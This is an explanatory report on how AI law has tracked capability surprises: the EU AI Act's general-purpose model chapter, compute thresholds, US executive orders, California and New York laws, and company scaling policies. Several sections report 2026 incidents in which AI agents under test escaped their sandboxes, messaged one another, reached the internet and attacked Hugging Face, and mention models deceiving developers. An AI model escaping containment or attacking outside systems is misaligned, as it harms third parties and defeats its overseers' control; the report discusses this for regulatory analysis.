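EU lawmakers were already considering rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, although the usual account, given in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, is that they meant to regulate only applications until ChatGPT led them to cover the underlying models too. The Council, which represents national governments, took up general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Its first draft would have left most such systems outside the AI Act. The text that ministers agreed on 6 December 2022 would instead apply some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with the Commission settling the details later. Negotiators had finished that text before ChatGPT was released on 30 November.

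The European Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023 when ChatGPT was already famous, went further. It would have required developers of "foundation models" to assess and reduce risks and register their models. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that model developers should follow codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against strict rules for models.

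In December 2023, negotiators compromised on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It requires every developer of such a model to provide some information about it. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems based on their risks but general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

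| Step | Date | Full months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament votes for duties on foundation models | June 2023 | 6 |
| Negotiators agree on the new chapter | December 2023 | 12 |
| The EU publishes the Act | July 2024 | 19 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| The Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | 44 |

The lawmakers agreed quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards. They were lucky that the bill could still be changed when ChatGPT appeared. If it had appeared two years later, they would have needed a new law to amend the old one.

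### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk uses, the central part of the 2021 proposal, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council approved it in June 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties were due to begin. It postpones the duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postpones them from August 2027 to August 2028.

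Lawmakers gave their reasons for delaying the duties in the regulation's recitals, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and companies would have faced higher costs than expected if the duties had begun anyway. The original lawmakers had misjudged how fast standards bodies and governments would work. None of the stated reasons concerns a new ability of AI models.

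The record supports the complaint about standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the duties were due to begin, and the rest were still unfinished.

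Politicians also wanted to help European companies compete. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) connects the amendment to a Commission campaign against unnecessary regulatory burdens. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. On that view, the Act's problems will still be there in December 2027.

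One part of the amendment does refer to technology. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Recital 10 justifies the ban by "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems. The ability dates back to at least 2019, when an app called DeepNude produced fake nude pictures of women, but such tools have since become easier to use and available to more people.

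This ban also departs from the 2021 method of relying on a system's intended purpose. It covers systems intended to make such images, but also systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce them and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. A company can't escape the ban by declaring a harmless purpose. Elsewhere in the same amendment, though, lawmakers again relied on intended purpose when they narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to parts that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

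### Who enforces the rules for general-purpose models

The delay did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company merely for refusing to supply information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

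The Commission does this work through its AI Office. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. It can also consult a panel of 60 outside scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

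The office has so few people that it has to choose its cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology both worry that regulators will prepare for the most recent surprise. Touzet, whose group campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not neglect biological risks just because nothing visible has happened yet. Lazaro Cabrera told Bertuzzi that the office should not let headlines about hacking distract it from discrimination and other harms to people's rights.

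### Whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of a test

The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026 happened while people were testing models. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The drafters assumed that a model could do little harm to outsiders until customers had it.

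In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that this exclusion probably puts the Hugging Face break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. The duty to report serious incidents applies to developers whose models are already on the market, but this model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

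The exclusion ends, however, once a developer puts a system into service, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that this could include use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. This argument is stronger for a model that employees already rely on than for one that is only being evaluated. Küsters describes one unreleased model, but Stan reports that two models took part in the break-in, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If either was already on sale, OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exclusion for that model.

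Article 2(8)'s exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is certainly acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. That definition fits poorly because OpenAI never intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. The concept of intended purpose, which dates from 2021, again makes the law hard to apply to unintended behavior.

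A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests interpreting it by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it is small in scale and done "under controlled conditions". A company that trains a small model to study how deception arises would fit this description, but one that tests its next product at full scale probably would not. Conditions also stop being controlled once agents have reached the internet. Pistillo accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since research at CERN's particle collider is undoubtedly scientific despite its large scale.

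The ability of agents to break out surprised many people, but lawyers had noticed the gap in the law 15 months before the break-in. In April 2025, *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they were asking whether the Act applied during development and how far the research exemption went. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 without settling the matter.

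Academic researchers have the opposite complaint. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that scientists routinely publish their models online alongside their papers, which could subject them to the same obligations as Google or Anthropic. The exemption may thus exclude a university laboratory that shares a harmless model while covering a company that tests a dangerous one in private.

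### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office asked whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

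On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes how the Commission might get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, rather than treating the tests themselves as the violation. Both companies already sell powerful models in the EU and must assess the risks of those models. It is unclear whether that duty extends to what an unreleased model does in the laboratory.

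### The American order of 2023 and the Californian veto

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Like the EU's compute threshold, this requirement was based on the assumption that danger would come from the largest models. In a memorandum a year later, Pistillo notes, Biden also told the Commerce Department to test whether AI could automate the development of other powerful models.

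Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Republicans said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days later, Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American AI leadership. Biden's order ended because the presidency changed hands, and a president can easily cancel a predecessor's executive order. Nobody had shown that models were less capable than Biden's officials had feared, and OpenAI had announced o3's surprising results only a month before the revocation.

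California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, warning in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In 2021 the EU had started from a similar principle of regulating systems by their use.

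Newsom's first reason was a forecast about capabilities. It hasn't had a clear test, but the most serious known break-ins of 2026 involved leading models from two of the largest developers, the kind of company the bill targeted. Newsom also faced pressure from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Californian members of Congress, who had all opposed the bill.

### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they wrote that evidence of models helping novices with chemical and biological weapons had grown since their March draft. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

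SB 53 addresses the problem that the EU left open. As Pistillo points out, it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the *internal* use of their models. Its reporting rule is narrower, because a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that harms only computers may therefore fall outside that part of the rule, though a separate part covers models that deceive their own developers in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

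New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. One change removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The change came after companies lobbied for a lighter law and Hochul sought rules that matched California's, not after any sudden fall in the danger.

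### A lawsuit under general law and three bills in Congress

Existing general law can fill some gaps. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that a company hacked by an AI agent has the same duties to report the breach as any other victim. It is less clear who must answer for what the agent did. It is also less clear who committed an offence, because laws against computer misuse generally assume a human attacker.

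Alabama opened an investigation in August, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under general law. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court has to decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, it will need evidence about whether the agents' capabilities were a surprise. A company whose own staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May has a weaker defence than one that nobody could have warned.

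A lawsuit can address abilities that no legislator foresaw, but it comes after the harm, and companies learn what the law required only when a court decides.

Members of Congress want federal rules that apply earlier. In July, Soares reported proposals for a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend a model in an emergency. By early December there were three major bills, none of which had passed. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

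- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without anyone intending it.

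The SAFE AI Act's liability rule resolves the question HSF Kramer left open, and its evaluators could see pre-release tests. But most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

### Politics, lobbying and surprise

A sceptic can object that these laws changed because of elections, lobbying and trade disputes, and that surprising technology was mostly a pretext. Lawmakers' statements are weak evidence either way, because politicians will mention ChatGPT to seem alert or late standards to please industry. The timing of each change is better evidence, as is whether the best-organised lobby opposed it.

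| Change | Role of capability surprise | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU chapter on general-purpose models | Large | Council work already under way; lobbying over how strict to be |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | None that lawmakers stated | Late standards and authorities; competitiveness |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual images | Small, since use spread more than ability grew | Public anger |
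| Biden's order of 2023 | Probably substantial | A president willing to act without Congress |
| Its revocation | None | Change of president |
| Veto of SB 1047 | A forecast, not a surprise | Industry opposition |
| California's SB 53 | Moderate | A narrower bill that companies could accept |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably moderate | Lobbying over its strength; wish to match California |
| EU inquiries and California's lawsuit | Large | New EU powers; existing state law |

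The sceptic is right about more of these changes than a history of technology would suggest, clearly so for the revocation and the postponement. The objection is weakest for the EU's chapter on models. Lobbyists wanted fewer duties for model developers, yet Parliament added duties within seven months of ChatGPT's release, and most of them survived opposition from three of the EU's largest governments. Lobbying explains why the chapter is milder than Parliament wanted, but it doesn't explain the chapter's existence. ChatGPT doesn't deserve all the credit either, since the Council's earlier drafts show that governments were already moving towards some rule for general-purpose AI.

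ChatGPT also surprised lawmakers much more than it surprised engineers. It ran on a model descended from GPT-3, which software developers had been paying to use for two years. The EU's drafters would have benefited more from trying existing models than from better forecasts of what models could do.

How much these rules matter could still depend on politics. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. The administration had reacted angrily in July when the Commission moved to fine Google €890 million under a different law, and Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

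## Training compute as a legal stand-in for capability

The EU's negotiators used training compute to decide which general-purpose models should carry the stricter duties, because they had no agreed list of dangerous abilities and no test that could sort models before they existed. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need because it has to set aside the chips.

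### Why lawmakers chose training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It rises with capability, as scaling laws would suggest, and developers can report it as a single number.

The biggest advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before there are any test scores. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts.

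The officials also explain why they did not list abilities. General-purpose models can do too many things to list precisely, and many companies need a simple way to check whether the law applies to them. A compute threshold also leaves out most universities and start-ups, because large training runs are expensive.

*Training Compute Thresholds* lists another advantage, that outsiders can verify the compute figure, but so far this is mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies do record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but those records don't cover developers that own their chips.

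### Estimating a model's training compute

For an ordinary large language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6·N·D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

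Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training on 16.7 trillion tokens would reach the threshold, but a developer that planned to use that much text could stay below it by leaving out a tenth. At the exponent Kaplan's team found in 2020, a tenth less compute raises the loss by only about half a percent.

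The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. If a developer reports 9×10²⁴ floating-point operations, the true figure could be from 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵, so an honest report can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Developers can also calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With Nvidia's H100 chips at half their top speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

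### What the lines of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ set off

European and American lawmakers set their main training-compute thresholds a factor of ten apart. The EU also has a much lower threshold, which the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

| Rule | Line | What crossing it sets off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Basic duties: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | In use |
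| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| Biden's order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the US government, including safety test results | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety plans and the ability to shut the model down | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force |

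*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, about 20 models seemed to be over 10²⁵ operations, but none was known to be over 10²⁶. No model is therefore publicly known to have crossed the American order's main threshold in the order's first fourteen months.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must meet the duties for systemic-risk models while the Commission decides. The developer can't cite its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission wants to know what the model could do without them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk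 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

The Act counts the *cumulative* computation used in training. As the European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows, this covers work meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines fill in the details:

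- If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100.
- If it combines existing models, it must count the computation that went into each.
- It need not count safety tests, failed experiments or artificial data that anyone can download.
- If it trains a model on a larger model's outputs, it need not count what the larger model cost to train.

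These details can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The model in the example is 10²⁴ FLOP below it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so using a model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data would use up that margin, even if the developer discarded most of them.

The broad definition also partly addresses an early worry about reasoning models. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU's compute threshold might miss the source of these models' abilities unless officials interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The Commission did so five months later. Its general rule counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, which should include most reinforcement learning. The rule still excludes the computation that customers use when they run the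 finished model.

### How ability grows without crossing the line

Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. The computation needed for a given performance may fall by a factor of three a year, which is within the range Bengio and colleagues report. At that rate, a model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would perform like one trained with 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP in 2023.

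Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability in a narrow field with little computation. Pistillo and Villalobos point to Minerva, a Google model that became much better at mathematics after further training that used less than a tenth of its original compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, that is over 3×10²⁴ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

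Distillation lets a small model benefit from the compute used to train a larger one, but the small model's training compute total doesn't include it. Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators should adjust for the compute this saves, though they admit that the available estimates of the saving come from experiments not designed to measure it.

Tools and prompting add ability after training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated how much training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. For most techniques, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some more than twenty times. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On a task where the gain was fivefold, the example model would perform like one trained with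 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP. These figures are dated because the review came out before reasoning models. The gains also varied so much between tasks that they should not simply be multiplied together.

Gains from inference compute are the hardest of these for a training threshold to account for. An early measurement comes from ARC-AGI, the reasoning test behind Bengio's late note to his 2025 report. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. The extra compute roughly halved the model's errors without any more training.

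Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for converting one kind of computation into the other:

effective training compute ≈ C × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

Ord estimates that multiplying a model's inference compute by N improves its performance about as much as multiplying its training compute by N^0.7. By this estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6×10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP would need only 16% more inference compute to perform like one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and 31 times as much to perform like one at the American threshold of 10²⁶. Ord bases the exponent of 0.7 on studies that put it between 0.5 and 1. Over that range, the 31 could be anything from 11 to about 120.

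The rule has limits, because more inference helps most where a model can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving at some point however long the model works. Ord expected developers to keep raising that ceiling, and noted that o3 could already make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

The software around a model can matter as much as the time it has to think. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must discover. At its release in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The rise since March came partly from newly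 trained models, but the gap of about 30 points between the two November scores came from how the testers ran the model. A regulator could not have predicted from Astra's training compute which of the two scores to expect.

### The objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the broadest objection in 2024, before the first reasoning models. She argued that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that thresholds miss many dramatic improvements because these add nothing to training compute. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who worries that developers will design models to fall just under the threshold without making them any safer.

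Ord objects that a training compute threshold regulates models rather than their use. It sorts them into those that could be dangerous and those that couldn't, much as a law might ban a type of weapon. If a model becomes dangerous only when someone runs it for long enough, the law has to regulate how people use it. That is harder, because the same model would be above the line for one customer and below it for another.

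CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, considers the AI Act's compute threshold a departure from the technology-neutral approach of the 2021 proposal. A threshold measured in training operations favours one way of building AI and may stop making sense if developers find another.

Researchers have begun to study how inference could be regulated. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what models do in use, such as making providers check who their customers are, as banks do. For fifteen of them, working technology already exists at a major provider. But none would be adequate against a well-equipped government running the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a downloaded model can remove the controls built into it. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than counting operations in a training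 run does.

### Whether compute works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter, which picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests then show what those models can do. On this view, many of the objections are irrelevant because the filter is not meant to measure danger. Even Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen.

This defence is a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models. The developer of such a model has to do some paperwork and testing, and can then show that the model is weak. The burden is somewhat heavier in Europe, because the full duties start at once. But a filter also has to let through only models that are safe to ignore, and the defence is weaker on that point.

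The break-in at Hugging Face is the easiest case for the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It involved OpenAI's leading models, which are almost certainly over the threshold, so regulators using it would look at the right company. The threshold would not have helped them work out what to look for, because the problem came from agents that found ways to communicate.

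o3 is a harder case, and the answer depends on the line. Ord thought that a research tool based on o3 might outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while staying technically below that figure. If so, a filter at 10²⁶ would have missed the model that outscored expert virologists in 2025. The EU's lower line probably would have caught it, because GPT-4 and similar models were already above 10²⁵.

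ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, is below both thresholds. Its training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, and its guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling physical systems. Biden's order handled this kind of model more directly, with a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

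The EU can designate models that the compute threshold misses, but officials must first know about them. Developers of models below the threshold have no duty to notify officials. The Commission's panel of outside scientists can raise an alert, but it too must first learn of the model, most likely after its release. For models below the threshold, the EU therefore loses the early warning that made training compute attractive.

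### Why a fixed line fails in both directions

Lawmakers want to use a threshold to identify both the most advanced models of the day, which is how the Act defines systemic risk, and every model that can do something dangerous. The most advanced models need more training compute every year, while the compute needed for any particular ability falls.

Suppose a company trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 and then increased its training compute fivefold each year, in line with the trend for the largest models. Three years later it would be using 1.25×10²⁷ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would use less than 1% of that compute. The law would still presume that this model was among the most advanced, even though it would be far behind them.

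Suppose a dangerous ability took 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute with 2023 methods. If better methods cut that by a factor of three each year, it would take 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. A developer could then train a model with that ability using well under 10²⁵ FLOP, even without tools or extra inference compute.

Moving the compute threshold can correct only one of these errors. If the EU raised it to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the rules would stop covering many ordinary models but would miss more dangerous ones. Lowering it to 10²⁴ would miss fewer, but the AI Office, which already has to choose which cases to pursue, would have to deal with many more developers.

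### Proposals to change the threshold

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the compute threshold. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted this to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. People who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice explained on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had written it for about five to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold might soon stop working as a way to identify the most advanced models.

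In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly. Ansari reports that they would also raise it to 10²⁶. Heim, one of the four researchers, defended thresholds as a filter in 2024. The recommendations are consistent with that position, because a filter needs adjusting as the models change.

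Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. Regulation would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as models above about 10²⁴ FLOP that were trained to make good use of extra inference compute. This would catch small reasoning models that a single high threshold would miss. Ord concedes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut, because officials would have to decide which kinds of training count. By 2026, most leading developers were selling reasoning models.

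Other proposals combine compute with different measures. Six studies that the research centre published in October 2025 propose a series of thresholds and several tiers of duties, according to *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025). California's SB 53 adds a company's revenue, which is easy to check but is a poor indicator of what its models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by the governor's academic advisers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to make sure they can replace the measure as well as the threshold's value.

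The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, but had not done so by late July 2026. An internal note from early that year listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk, though officials would need updated criteria to rely less on compute. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it.

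The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still sets the training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It requires the Commission to adjust the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for deciding whether an adjustment is needed.

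## Rules triggered by test results

A capability trigger depends on test results, unlike a compute threshold, which applies before anyone has tested the model. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) presents such triggers as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing development unnecessarily. The developer delays a model only if it has the ability named in the trigger and the required safeguards aren't ready.

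### The parts of a trigger

A trigger for hacking might have these five parts:

1. **An ability.** The model can take over a well-defended company network without human help.
2. **A test.** Professional hackers build 50 simulated networks for the model to attack.
3. **A result that counts.** The model takes over at least ten of them.
4. **A duty.** The developer may not release the model until it has safeguards that block such attacks.
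5. **A margin.** The developer starts work on the safeguards at a lower score, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build.

Under such a rule, the duty begins when a test shows that a model has the ability, whether in 2027 or 2040. This is a large advantage, because AI researchers were recently wrong by almost three decades about the timing of AI progress in mathematics. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests as tripwires rather than forecasts.

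The margin, however, depends on a forecast of how fast models improve. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the alarm should go off at

A = D / 2^((T + S)/d)

D is the dangerous level of the ability and A is the alarm level. T is the time between tests, S is the time it takes to build the safeguards, and d is the doubling time, all in months. The formula allows for the worst case, in which a model passes the alarm level just after a test.

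Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous, developers test every six months, and the safeguards take another six months to build. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the alarm level should be about 12 hours. If it doubles every four months, the level should be five hours. A developer that expects the slower pace and sets the alarm at 12 hours could measure a horizon just below that level at one test and, if the faster pace holds, almost 35 hours at the next. Models would then reach 40 hours within a month, and the safeguards would be about five months late.

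The time needed for safeguards is also a guess. Anthropic had planned in its safety roadmap to explore isolated computer networks as a security measure, but after early discussions it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. If a safeguard takes two years and the horizon doubles every four months, the alarm level in the example falls to 13 minutes, which leading models passed in 2024.

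Someone must also decide which abilities the rule should name, and Karnofsky (2024) wrote a second paper on that question. A trigger therefore replaces the forecast of a date with three other forecasts. These are easier to make, but a mistake in any of them can leave the safeguards late or missing.

### How the company frameworks changed

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person history by one of the people who developed the idea, traces companies' test-triggered rules to work with METR in 2023. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework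 in May 2024.

Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold margin in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict margins with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how much models would improve. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. This may well have improved the tests, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin, and the policy no longer specified one.

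Under the October 2024 revision, Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It had sensible reasons for this change. The best tests changed often, and a fixed test could miss a new danger or be triggered too early. But outsiders can check a stated score more easily than an argument.

The duties changed most in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped the pledge to pause, partly because executives saw no sense in binding themselves while competitors went ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July,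 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a model in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI but can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise its main duty is to explain itself in a Risk Report every three to six months.

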